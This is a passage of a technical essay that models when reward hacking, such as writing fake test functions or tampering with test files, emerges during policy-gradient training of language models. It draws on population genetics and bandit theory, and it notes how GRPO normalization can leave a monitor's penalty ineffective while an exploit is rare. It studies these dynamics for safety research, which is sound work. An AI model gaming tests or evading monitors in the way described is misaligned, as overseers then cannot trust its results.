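The 69 generations match the delay of the earlier baseline exploit, which started at 0.1% of rollouts and gained 0.1 in log-odds per step. A surviving mutant in effect starts from 10 copies in 10,000, which is also 0.1%.

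In this example, the wait for a successful mutant is far longer than the change that follows. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* describes this pattern as long periods of stasis broken by fast transitions. On a chart, it would look much like the onset of reward hacking, but the wait has a different cause in each case.

### A missed exploit is not extinct

A softmax policy gives every response a nonzero probability, so an exploit missing from one batch can still appear in the next, unlike a mutation with no carriers left.

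In the two-arm model, a batch without a hit leaves the exploit's probability p unchanged when the baseline is the average reward of the group or batch, because the ordinary rollouts' advantages sum to zero and their effects on the log-odds cancel. p can therefore stay at p0 until the first hit. This also means that Haldane's 2s has no direct counterpart in training, since an exploit doesn't need an unbroken line of descendants to remain possible.

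True extinction can happen in a different kind of training, which Gilestro models as a series of learners, each fitted to a finite sample of its predecessor's output. In the simplest version, the new learner's probabilities equal the frequencies in the sample, which is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. An item missing from the sample then has zero probability from that point on unless real data bring it back. Among the trained networks Gilestro tested, the sequence generators gave some probability even to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. Policy-gradient training is even further from the Wright–Fisher process because each batch only adjusts an existing policy.

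The noise in gradient training also doesn't automatically behave like drift in a population. Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that stochastic gradient descent can simulate evolution faithfully, but only with added noise whose size depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the population's variance. The noise from sampling a batch of rollouts has other causes and isn't guaranteed to follow this relationship.

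An exploit can still be lost in practice if training never samples it. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step samples 256,000 responses, and an exploit with a probability of one in a million has a 77% chance of never appearing among them. Other learning can also push the exploit's probability down until the expected wait is longer than the rest of the run. Some sampling methods discard very unlikely tokens, so an exploit that needs one of those tokens has zero probability of being sampled.

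### Standing variation and new mutations

A population can adapt to a new environment through mutations that arise after the change or through variants that were already present, known as standing variation. In *Soft sweeps*, Hermisson and Pennings (2005) find that weakly favored variants are much more likely to take over if they come from standing variation, because some of those variants are already common enough to escape early loss.

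The strength of selection also matters less on this route. For a variant that used to be neutral, Hermisson and Pennings approximate the chance of adapting from standing variation as 1 − (1+R)^(−Θ), where R is proportional to the variant's new advantage and Θ to the supply of mutations. If Θ is 0.04, raising R from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the chance only from 24% to 31%. The same change would raise a single new mutant's chance of survival about tenfold, as long as its advantage remained small.

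Most exploits resemble standing variation more than new mutations. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* questions whether sweeps from standing variation are as common in nature as many biologists believe, and notes that they require a shift that makes a neutral or harmful variant advantageous. The start of training on a flawed reward is such a shift. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the model already wrote "copper" in 0.31% of its forest stories before anything rewarded the word. Describing an exploit in the prompt, as Golechha and colleagues did, probably works by raising the exploit's initial frequency.

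The waiting-time formula still resembles the one for new mutations, with N·p0 in place of the mutation supply N·U. A biological variant at a frequency of 0.01% in a large population has many carriers, and selection acts on all of them in every generation. A policy has no carriers between batches, so training can strengthen the exploit only on steps that sample it. The new-mutation model fits better when an exploit depends on a skill the model lacks at first. For example, a model that can't yet edit files has almost no chance of tampering with a test file, but ordinary training that teaches it to edit files would make the exploit possible.

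All carriers of the winning variant descend from one original copy in a hard sweep, and from several in a soft sweep. A policy has no lineages, but an exploit can take several forms, such as different ways to write a fake test function. If a hit strengthens only the form that the model sampled, the first form to appear gets a lead, and the takeover looks like a hard sweep. If the forms share enough of the model's internal computation, a hit on one strengthens them all, and several can spread together, as in a soft sweep.

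Charlesworth notes that populations under the same selection pressure may adapt through different mutations, as with human resistance to malaria, because chance determines which mutations survive. Training runs with identical setups could end up with different exploits for a similar reason, especially when rewarding one form of an exploit strengthens only that form.

### From the first hit to steady growth

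The first hit makes the exploit more likely, which shortens the wait for the next hit. This repeats until batches contain about one exploit on average, at p = 1/N, or 0.39% for a batch of 256. This point is the nearest equivalent to establishment, although the exploit's growth becomes steadier there, rather than its survival more certain.

Suppose each hit multiplies the exploit's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Going from 0.01% to 0.39% requires an increase of 3.67 in log-odds, which takes eight hits. After k hits the probability is about p0·e^(0.5k), so the average wait for the next one is

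e^(−0.5k) / (N·p0) = 39.1 × 0.607^k steps

Each wait is close to exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation roughly equals its average. The waits are independent, so their variances add.

| Hit | Exploit probability before the hit | Average wait (steps) | Share of the total wait | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 39.1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.016% | 23.7 | 24% | 23% |
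| 3 | 0.027% | 14.4 | 15% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 8.7 | 9% | 3% |
| 5 to 8 | 0.074% to 0.33% | 11.6 in total | 12% | 2% |

The average waits add up to 97.5 steps. The model learns only at the end of each step, which raises the average total to about 99 steps, with a standard deviation of about 49. The first three hits account for 79% of the average wait and 95% of the variance, so most of the difference between two runs comes from the timing of three rollouts out of some 20,000.

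The smooth version of this process follows the plain-gradient law, dz/dt = 0.5·N·p, and reaches the same point in 76 steps. The random process is slower because the exploit's probability stays flat until the next hit, while in the smooth version it grows a little on every step.

GRPO should also follow the plain-gradient law at this stage, because a lone success in a group of 16 always gets an advantage of 3.87, however rare the exploit is overall. So at very low frequencies, halving p0 should double GRPO's delay, rather than multiply it by 1.4 as under the square-root law.

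Prime Intellect's results for its two rarest words are consistent with this, although the words' initial frequencies are very uncertain. "Tuesday" was initially half as common as "copper" and took at least 2.2 times as long to appear in half of the stories.

The same data show that the wait for the first hit can be a small part of the delay. At a frequency of 0.16% and a batch size of 128, the first "Tuesday" story should have appeared after about five or six steps, but the run needed more than 100 steps for such stories to reach half of the samples. If every hit raised the odds by the same proportion, a delay that long would imply an increase of only about 5% per hit.

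### The predicted spread between identical runs

The effect of a single hit therefore determines how much identical runs should differ. If each hit adds c to the log-odds, summing the waits as a geometric series gives

average ≈ 1 / (N·p0·(1−e^(−c)))

standard deviation ≈ 1 / (N·p0·√(1−e^(−2c)))

When c is small, the standard deviation divided by the average is close to √(c/2). The next table shows the time to reach p = 1/N for four values of c, again with N = 256 and p0 = 0.0001.

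| Log-odds gained per hit (c) | Hits needed | Average time (steps) | Standard deviation (steps) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 367 | 3,800 | 278 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 400 | 92 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 45 | 39 | 87% |

Small hits make the exploit slow but predictable because the delay averages over hundreds of draws, while large hits make it fast and erratic. In practice, c depends on the learning rate, group size and batch size. If the exploit is rarer but c stays the same, the mean and standard deviation of the delay increase by almost the same factor, so the relative spread hardly changes.

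When c is 0.5, the exploit needs only a few more steps to go from 1/N to half of the rollouts, so nearly all the uncertainty about onset comes from the time before it appears once per batch. About 90% of runs would reach 1/N between steps 40 and 190. Roughly one run in seven would still be below 1/N after 150 steps, with a hack rate hard to distinguish from that of a policy that would never cheat. If hits are this large, one clean run is weak evidence that the next will also be clean. For the "Tuesday" run, where the hits seem to have been about a tenth as large, the same model predicts a standard deviation of about 16 steps around a delay of 100.

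In biological sweeps, the arrival of a surviving mutant is much less predictable than the time it takes to spread. Desai and Fisher find that the spreading time varies by about 1/s generations, which is 10 generations out of roughly 69 in the example with 10,000 individuals. The wait for that mutant averages 570 generations, with a standard deviation of about the same size. In training, by contrast, the random and steady phases have no clear boundary, because every hit changes the rate at which later hits arrive.

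The spread would be wider if some hits lowered the exploit's odds. An attempted exploit can fail, for example because the fake test function contains a bug. If the other 15 rollouts in the group solve the problem honestly, GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of −3.87, equal in size and opposite in sign to the advantage of a lone success. If 80% of hits multiply the odds by e^0.5 and the other 20% divide them by the same amount, the average time to reach 1/N rises from 99 steps to about 210.

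If the success rate is between 50% and about 62%, every run still reaches the exploit eventually, but the average time is infinite. A few early failures lower the probability of the exploit, so the run samples it less often and has to wait longer for a chance to recover. These very long waits make the average infinite. Kimura found a related effect in populations, where small random fluctuations in a mutation's advantage reduce its chance of survival from 2s to about 2s minus the variance of the fluctuations. A population can lose such a mutation permanently, whereas a policy keeps a small chance of sampling the exploit, though the run may end before it does.

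## How training can settle on ordinary behavior before the exploit is found

In the two-arm model, a batch that contains no exploit leaves the exploit's probability unchanged, but only because the baseline equals the batch's average reward. With a lower baseline, every ordinary rollout can have a positive advantage. The update then makes ordinary behavior more likely just because the policy sampled it, and the exploit becomes less likely with every batch that doesn't contain it. If the exploit's probability falls fast enough, the policy may never sample it, however high its reward.

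### Baselines and committal behavior

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that baselines affect which behavior a policy settles on. Researchers have mostly treated them as a way to reduce the variance of updates, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

Their main example is a bandit with three arms, which always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, the policy chooses the best arm about 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%. It learns by a sampled natural gradient. When it draws an arm with probability π and reward r, that arm's logit changes by

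α · (r − b) / π

where α is the step size and b the baseline. The variance of this update is lowest at one particular baseline and rises equally on either side of it. Chung and colleagues compared a baseline 0.5 below that point with one 0.5 above it, so the average update and the variance were the same. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm. With the lower one, some runs ended up at the middle arm.

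The sign of the advantage, r − b, explains the difference. At the start, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.98, so the other two are about 0.48 and 1.48. With a baseline of 0.48, drawing the middle arm gives an advantage of 0.22. The policy becomes more likely to draw that arm again, and each further draw raises its probability again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. With a baseline of 1.48, even the best arm has a negative advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat whichever arm it has just drawn and keeps trying the others.

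Some runs also got stuck when they used the minimum-variance baseline itself. That baseline is an average of the rewards weighted toward the rarest arm, so it can drop below 0.7 once the worst arm becomes the rarest. Runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline converged to the best arm, though sometimes slowly. This baseline rises toward 0.7 as the policy concentrates on the middle arm, so the middle arm's advantage disappears.

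With two arms, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favor the better arm, even when the policy draws the worse one. The policy's true average reward always lies in that range. In practice, though, the baseline comes from sampled rollouts, so an update from a batch without the exploit favors neither arm.

If the baseline is a running average of past rewards, it lags behind when ordinary behavior is improving quickly. Recent ordinary rollouts then tend to beat the baseline, and training becomes committal. GRPO avoids this lag by computing its baseline from the current group.

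### The chance of never trying the better arm

Chung and colleagues also studied a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, which gives the worse arm an advantage of 1 when it is drawn. Suppose the better arm starts at 1% and the step size is 0.1. Under the sampled natural gradient, each draw of the worse arm lowers the better arm's log-odds by slightly more than 0.1. If the policy keeps drawing the worse arm, its chance of drawing the better one falls from 1% to 0.90%, then 0.82%, and so on. Over infinitely many draws, these chances sum to only about 0.105.

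Multiplying together the chances of a miss on every draw gives a 90.0% probability that the policy never tries the better arm. (The closed-form lower bound printed in the paper gives 90.3%, which is slightly too high.)

From the same starting point, the plain softmax gradient lowers the better arm's log-odds by only 0.1 × p with each draw of the worse arm, so each reduction gets smaller as the better arm becomes rarer. After n draws of the worse arm in a row, p is about 1/(100 + 0.1n).

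| Draws so far, all of the worse arm | Better arm's probability, natural gradient | Better arm's probability, plain gradient | Chance of such a streak, natural gradient | Chance of such a streak, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37% | 0.99% | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.00005% | 0.91% | 90% | 38% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.50% | 90% | 0.1% |

In the other 10% of natural-gradient runs, the better arm takes over almost at once. Drawing it at a probability of 1% raises its log-odds by 0.1 × 2/0.01, or 20, from −4.6 to about 15 in one update. The smooth replicator law describes only the average change, a rise of 0.1 per draw, which combines rare jumps of 20 or more with frequent drops of 0.1. Dividing by the arm's probability therefore makes a takeover faster but also makes the policy more likely to never find the better arm.

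Larger step sizes have a similar effect. Chung and colleagues ran the two-arm bandit 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. The worse arm won out in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Runs with larger steps also settled sooner.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behavior into a number. They imagine that the policy draws the same arm a on every step and ask how quickly the arm's probability π_t(a) approaches one. The committal rate κ is the largest power α for which

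t^α · (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. (Strictly, it is the supremum of such powers.) If the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t, κ is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, κ is infinite. If it doesn't shrink at all, κ is 0.

The dividing line is at κ = 1. Let q_t be the chance of drawing some other arm at step t after an unbroken run of arm a. The chance that the run never ends is

(1−q_1)(1−q_2)(1−q_3)…

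This infinite product is positive if the sum of the q_t is finite, and zero if the sum is infinite. If q_t shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, so the expected number of later draws of other arms is also finite, and the policy may never draw another arm. If q_t shrinks like 1/t, the sum is infinite, so the policy is certain to draw another arm eventually.

Mei and colleagues prove that a policy is guaranteed to reach the best arm only if the committal rate κ is at most 1 for every worse arm. With positive rewards and no baseline, the sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate, because each draw raises the arm's logit by at least a constant amount. It therefore has a positive probability of settling on any arm, including the worst. The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. As an arm's probability π approaches 1, the factor 1−π in its update shrinks, so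 further draws of that arm change its logit less and less.

A low committal rate does not guarantee success. For example, an algorithm that never updates has κ = 0 but learns nothing. With a baseline above every reward, the natural gradient lowers the probability of each action it samples and never settles.

With exact gradients, the natural gradient method approaches the best arm exponentially fast, while the plain gradient method's shortfall in reward shrinks only like 1/t. With sampled gradients, the plain method still reaches the best arm, but the natural method can fail to. Mei and colleagues show that this trade-off is general for algorithms that commit to some worse arm as fast as to the best one. Such an algorithm cannot both be certain to reach the best arm and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. Their analysis assumes that each arm's reward is fixed and positive.

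A suitable baseline can change which side of the trade-off a method falls on. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t when its baseline is the policy's true average reward. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

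### Guarantees for the plain gradient

Mei, Zhong and colleagues later proved, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023), that even with noisy rewards, the plain softmax method reaches the best arm with probability one at a small constant learning rate. The expected shortfall in reward falls like 1/t. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two arms have the same average reward. It also requires a tiny learning rate. With four arms, rewards between −1 and 1, and a smallest gap of 0.15 between average rewards, its formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00007.

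*Small steps no more* (2025) removed the limit on the learning rate. Under the same assumptions about rewards, the method reaches the best arm with probability one at any constant learning rate. The proof first shows that the policy must draw at least two arms infinitely often. If it drew only one arm from some point on, the probabilities of the other arms would have a finite sum, and the softmax update would keep every logit finite. Every arm would then keep at least some fixed probability, so the policy would go on drawing all of them, which is a contradiction. Among the arms drawn infinitely often, the worst has a lower reward than the policy's average, so its logit falls. The same argument then applies to the next-worst arm, and so on until only the best is left.

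In the paper's simulations, the learning rate still made a large difference. With four arms, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the best arm after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were. Most of the other runs at these high rates reached a small error faster than the runs at lower rates.

The two-arm calculation shows how a certain discovery can still take this long. For the plain gradient, the chance of missing the better arm n times in a row is about

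(1 + ηA·p0·n)^(−1/(ηA))

where A is the worse arm's advantage. If p0 is 1% and ηA is 10, half of the runs have not tried the better arm after 10,000 draws. A quarter have still not tried it after 10 million.

### Learning rates and failed runs

Regret is the total reward a policy gives up compared with always choosing the best arm. If regret grows logarithmically, making a run ten times longer adds only a fixed amount to the total regret. When the best arm is an exploit, low regret means that the exploit took over early.

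For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp threshold at a learning rate η roughly equal to the reward gap Δ. Below it, regret is always logarithmic. Above it, regret in some bandits grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1−Δ/η), where T is the number of draws. Denisov and Walton had earlier proved a logarithmic regret bound for SAMBA, a related algorithm that adjusts the probabilities directly rather than through a softmax. That bound also requires a learning rate below the gap.

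Baudry and colleagues tested the threshold on two arms that give a reward of either 1 or −1. The better arm gives 1 on 55% of draws and the other on 50%, so their mean rewards differ by 0.1. The policy starts with a 50% chance of choosing each arm. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs that did worse overall than choosing at random.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 draws | After 10,000 draws | After 20,000 draws |
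|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Making the run four times longer removes more than nine-tenths of the failures at a learning rate of 0.05, but only about a fifth at 0.5. At the higher rate, the cause is noisy rewards. A few unlucky early losses make the policy draw the better arm too rarely to correct the mistake.

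The average wait can also be infinite for an exploit that sometimes fails, as in the earlier example with failed hits. This happens when the change in log-odds per hit exceeds ln(q/(1−q)), where q is the success rate. For the arm that succeeds 55% of the time, this limit is 0.2. Because the two logits move in opposite directions, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the log-odds by up to 0.2 per draw, so the limit matches the threshold that Baudry and colleagues found.

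### Many arms and near-ties

Baudry and colleagues prove that the safe learning rate must shrink at least in inverse proportion to the number of arms, K, and conjecture a threshold near 2Δ/K. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove logarithmic regret for learning rates below a limit that scales the same way. Their main analysis replaces individual draws with a continuous random process, and they report that the method carries over to discrete steps.

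A different problem arises when two good arms have nearly equal average rewards and many others have much lower ones. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the policy first shifts probability from the bad arms to both good ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, random noise determines which good arm becomes more likely. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one good arm has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one. Preventing this requires a learning rate no larger than roughly the square of the difference between the two good arms' average rewards. The result is for continuous time and requires more than a few arms; Lattimore believes it fails with three.

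In reward hacking, the two good arms could be a correct solution and an exploit that pays slightly more, while the bad arms are the many ways to fail. As training eliminates the failures, the model could settle on correct solutions and leave the exploit rare. Lattimore's policy starts with all arms equally likely, and an exploit that starts much rarer than correct solutions would be even less likely to overtake them.

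The companion paper *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for ordinary discrete updates when the learning rate is small enough. The proof allows several arms to tie for the highest reward, which matters because an exploit and a correct solution often receive the same reward, as they do under the scoring rule of Deng and colleagues. In that case, convergence to the highest-reward behavior doesn't determine which of the two the model ends up with.

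### Lock-in during a short run

The plain-gradient results imply that if the exploit earns strictly more reward than anything else, lock-in can delay a takeover but not prevent it. But these results concern infinitely many steps, so they guarantee little about a run of a few hundred. Mei, Zhong and colleagues construct a bandit in which the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's initial probability, the same dependence as in the plain-gradient growth law.

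Jia and Ouyang's regret bound allows a similar delay. For two arms and little noise, one of its terms corresponds to about 1/(2ηΔp0) steps, which can be thousands if the exploit starts out rare. A 300-step run could therefore end with the exploit still rare without contradicting the theorem.

A less committal baseline doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. Mei, Zhong and colleagues gave the best of ten arms a starting probability of 2% or 3% and found that subtracting the average of past rewards slowed learning. While the policy mostly draws a worse arm, the baseline is close to that arm's reward, so a rare draw of the best arm raises its logit by little more than the difference between the two rewards. Without a baseline, the same draw raises the logit by nearly the full reward. The average change is the same either way, but the arm's probability grows faster as the arm becomes more common,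 so a few large jumps can make it take over sooner.

The guarantees also depend on the form of the update. Mei, Dai and colleagues show that dividing the sampled gradient by its length gives an infinite committal rate, as the natural gradient does. Language-model training usually rescales gradients too, through optimizers such as Adam, so the guarantees proved for the plain gradient may not apply.

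Repeating a run with different random seeds can uncover an exploit that a single run might miss. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that a modest number of independent natural-gradient runs will very probably include one that finds the best arm. In the example where each run has a 90% chance of missing it, 29 runs give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

The final hack rates of such runs should fall into two groups, near zero and near one. Baudry and colleagues saw this pattern in their ten-arm bandit, where most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. At the highest learning rate, about 30% failed. An average over seeds would hide the split, since a mean hack rate of 10% could come from one run that always uses the exploit and nine that never find it.

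## Group size, batch size and learning rate

The group size G, the batch size N and the learning rate η all affect how soon an exploit spreads. Increasing either G or N adds rollouts, but in the two-arm model a larger group gives each rare success more weight, while a larger batch mostly makes the outcome more predictable.

### A single success in a group

Suppose the exploit always earns Δ, everything else earns zero, and k of the G rollouts for a prompt use the exploit. The group's average reward is kΔ/G and its standard deviation is Δ√(k(G−k))/G. GRPO therefore gives each exploit rollout an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each of the others −√(k/(G−k)). A lone exploit gets

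advantage = √(G−1)

This is the earlier value of 3.87 for a group of 16, and it rises to 7.94 for a group of 64 and 15.97 for a group of 256. (Some implementations divide by G−1 instead of G when they compute the variance. The result is then (G−1)/√G, or 3.75 for a group of 16.)

Exploit and ordinary rollouts again push the log-odds z by 1−p and −p times their advantages. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the terms containing p cancel in the group's average:

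change in z = η√(k(G−k)) / G

The number of hits, k, is the only random quantity left. If Gp is far below one, a fraction Gp of groups contain one hit and nearly all the others contain none, so the average change is Gp × η√(G−1)/G, or ηp√(G−1). This is the plain-gradient law with a larger coefficient. If Gp is large, k stays close to Gp and the change is about η√(p(1−p)), which is the square-root law.

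The two formulas give the same value at p = 1/G. The next table compares them with the exact average over all values of k, for a group of 16 and a learning rate of one.

| Exploit probability | Exact average change in log-odds | p√(G−1) | √(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| 6.25% (1/G) | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 25% | 0.412 | 0.968 | 0.433 |

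The square-root law predicted that an exploit would grow from 0.1% to half of the rollouts in 63/η steps under GRPO. With groups of 16, the exact averages give about 270/η steps, because the exploit's share is below 1/G (1/16) for most of that time, and growth is slower there. The width barely changes, so abruptness rises from 5.9 to about 23. The square-root law would hold from the start only if groups contained thousands of rollouts.

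### A check from models that learn to abstain

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two regimes for models that earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get zero for declining to answer. Under this rule, a model can learn to decline almost everything, so answering becomes the rare behavior. The probability of answering falls instead of rising, but the dependence on p and G is the same.

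They enumerated all possible group outcomes. When p was well above 1/G, the average push was proportional to p raised to a power of 0.451 for groups of 64, 0.468 for groups of 256 and 0.479 for groups of 1,024, approaching the predicted 0.5. When p was far below 1/G, the push was proportional to p, and its size matched the √(G−1) formula to three decimal places.

They also measured the effect on a language model, in a rare direct test of group size. They trained a small four-parameter "answer or decline" head on the output of a frozen Qwen model, using answers graded in advance. The measured power was 0.507 with GRPO's normalization and 0.951 with only the mean subtracted, close to the predicted values of 0.5 and 1. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 moved the crossover between the two regimes by a factor of 3.79, against a prediction of about 4. This is good evidence for the arithmetic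 of GRPO's advantages, but weaker evidence about full training, where the model's other parameters change too.

Che and colleagues point out that when only one rollout in a group of G has a nonzero reward, its advantage is plus or minus √(G−1), whatever the size of the reward. Under GRPO, the size of a penalty therefore has no effect while the penalized behavior is rare. For example, say ordinary rollouts earn zero, an undetected exploit earns 1 point, and an exploit caught by a monitor earns −4.5. If the monitor misses 70% of exploits, an exploit loses 0.65 points on average, so the plain gradient would suppress it. GRPO would make it more common as long as it is rare, because a lone exploit is missed more often than it is caught.

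Once groups often contain several exploits, the size of the penalty starts to matter and updates begin to make the exploit less common. The exploit should then settle at a frequency of a few times 1/G. In this example, enumeration gives about 26% of rollouts with groups of 16 and about 6% with groups of 64. A hack rate that levels off well below 100% could therefore come from the normalization, and changing the group size would test this.

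An exploit gets the √(G−1) advantage only if nothing else in its group succeeds. If ordinary behavior solves the problem 20% of the time, most groups contain some honest successes, and the exploit's advantage is close to 2 in any large group. Group size therefore matters most on problems that the model almost never solves honestly. It matters little for methods that subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because group size then only scales the average update by (G−1)/G, which is already 0.94 for a group of 16.

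### Delay in steps and delay in rollouts

A batch of N rollouts contains N/G groups, and the update averages over them. Suppose that all prompts share the same log-odds. A lone hit then raises z by

c = η√(G−1) / N

This is the gain per hit that determined how much identical runs should differ. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of hits but halves the gain from each, so if c is small and the exploit starts far below 1/G, the delay is about 1/(ηp0√(G−1)) steps for any batch size. The delay in rollouts is N times that number.

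The next table shows what each change should do to the delay and to the relative spread between runs, which is about √(c/2).

| Change | Steps to onset | Rollouts to onset | Relative spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double N, keep G | unchanged | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| Double G, keep N | × 0.71 | × 0.71 | × 1.19 |
| Double both | × 0.71 | × 1.41 | × 0.84 |
| Double η | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 |

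Two runs with batch sizes of 256 and 1,024 should therefore reach onset at about the same step, but the second will have sampled four times as many rollouts by then. Comparing them by total rollouts would make the second run look much more resistant to the exploit, even though the two policies have followed nearly the same path.

The batch size no longer cancels out when single hits are large. If c is 2, much of the delay is the wait for the first hit, which a larger batch shortens. Doubling N then reduces the average number of steps by about 32%.

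Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every rollout gets the same reward and sample new ones until the batch is full. This filter can greatly shorten the delay in steps. If only the exploit earns reward and p is 0.1%, a group of eight has a 99.2% chance of containing no hit. The filter discards those groups, and the ones that remain usually contain one hit. The log-odds then rise by a constant η√(G−1)/G per step, as under the replicator law. With groups of 16, the exploit would go from 0.1% to 1/G in about 17/η steps, compared with roughly 260/η without the filter.

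Che and colleagues prove that the filter doesn't change the expected push per rollout. It makes progress per update look faster because each update uses more rollouts. Their calculated curves with and without the filter agree to six significant figures when plotted against rollouts. They couldn't check this on their language model because so few groups had varied rewards that the filter used up its sampling budget from the first step.

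In ordinary training, many groups mix honest successes and failures, and the filter keeps those too. The filter then speeds up the exploit only by as large a factor as it raises the share of informative groups. For example, if half of all groups normally have identical rewards, filtering them out would double that share and halve the delay in steps.

### Selection against chance

The plain policy gradient gives a simple measure of how much luck matters. The average change in z per step is the one from its growth law:

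mean = ηp(1−p)Δ

Let v be the variance of the advantages around zero. If it is the same for both behaviors, and the squared mean is small enough to ignore, the variance of the change is

variance = η²p(1−p)v / N

While the exploit is rare, v is close to the average squared advantage of the exploit rollouts, because they cause nearly all of the variation.

The mean represents selection and the variance represents drift. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

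ηv / (NΔ)

This ratio is measured in log-odds. For changes much larger than the ratio, selection dominates, and for much smaller ones, chance does. The exploit's probability has dropped out. If each step is small, a standard result for random walks gives the chance that the log-odds ever fall by h below their starting point:

e^(−2hNΔ/(ηv))

For example, suppose the exploit passes a test 55% of the time and ordinary behavior passes it 45% of the time, with one point for passing. Then Δ is 0.1 and v is about 0.25. With a single rollout per step and a learning rate of 0.12, there is a 1% probability that the exploit's odds will be halved at some point. With 256 rollouts per step, the learning rate would have to be about 31 to reach the same probability. At the batch sizes used for language models, chance is therefore unlikely to reverse even a weak advantage, and it mainly affects when the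 exploit starts to spread quickly.

When an exploit always succeeds and appears only once in its group, Δ becomes √(G−1) and v becomes G−1, so the ratio equals c, the gain from one hit. Larger groups therefore speed up selection but make luck slightly more important relative to selection.

### When the noise has the Wright–Fisher form

In a Wright–Fisher population of size N, sampling noise acts directly on a type's share. In a policy-gradient step, the noise is in the logits, and the softmax converts it into noise in the probabilities. The slope of the softmax is p(1−p), so the conversion multiplies the variance by [p(1−p)]².

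| Process | Variance of the change in log-odds | Variance of the change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Wright–Fisher population | 1 / (Np(1−p)) | p(1−p) / N |
| Natural gradient | η²v / (Np(1−p)) | η²v · p(1−p) / N |
| Plain gradient | η²v · p(1−p) / N | η²v · [p(1−p)]³ / N |
| GRPO, large groups, only the exploit rewarded | η²(1−2p)² / (4N) | η² · [p(1−p)(1−2p)]² / (4N) |

The natural gradient has Wright–Fisher noise with an effective population size of N/(η²v), at least for small steps and constant v. A simple Bush–Mosteller rule has this noise even for large steps. If both options give the same reward r, and k of N sampled choices are the exploit, averaging the rule over those choices changes the exploit's probability p by θr(k/N − p). When θr = 1, the new probability equals the sampled frequency k/N, exactly as in the Wright–Fisher model.

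The plain gradient changes the share of a rare behavior much less than the natural gradient does. For p = 1% and N = 256, a type's share in a population typically moves by 0.62 percentage points per generation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and advantages of typical size one, the share moves by 0.062 points per step under the natural gradient and by about 0.0006 under the plain gradient. Rare types have the least noisy log-odds under the plain gradient, whereas in a population they have the noisiest and easily go extinct.

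Rad and colleagues find Wright–Fisher noise in the sampled gradient and then add noise of the same form directly to the probabilities. That step fits the natural gradient, but in the softmax version of GRPO that they analyze elsewhere, the noise has to pass through the softmax first. They write that advantage normalization changes the noise only by a moderate factor, but the table shows that it also changes how the noise depends on p.

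*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* adds sampling noise to the probabilities from the start. Its update changes p by the learning rate η times the sum of the selection term and the gap between sampled and true frequencies. In the limit of small steps, the noise has variance (η/B)·p(1−p), where B is the batch size. (The main text omits η from this formula, but the appendix includes it.) Since B is at least one, η/B goes to zero as η does, and the noise disappears. The Wright–Fisher equation is therefore best read as an approximation for moderate learning rates, and only for updates that act on probabilities.

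### Neutral drift

Two behaviors are neutral if they earn the same average reward. In population genetics, one of two neutral variants eventually takes over by chance alone. Starting from an even split in a population of 256, this takes about 355 generations on average. With natural-gradient updates, a learning rate of 0.1 and v equal to one, it would take about 35,500 steps.

The plain gradient drifts even less. With the same settings and an even split at the start, the log-odds typically move by about 0.1 in 1,000 steps, which changes a behavior's share from 50% to 52.5% or 47.5%. If one behavior starts at 1%, the log-odds typically move by 0.02, so its share stays at about 1%. So neutral drift is a poor explanation for a rare exploit that takes over within a few hundred steps, unless the learning rate is very large.

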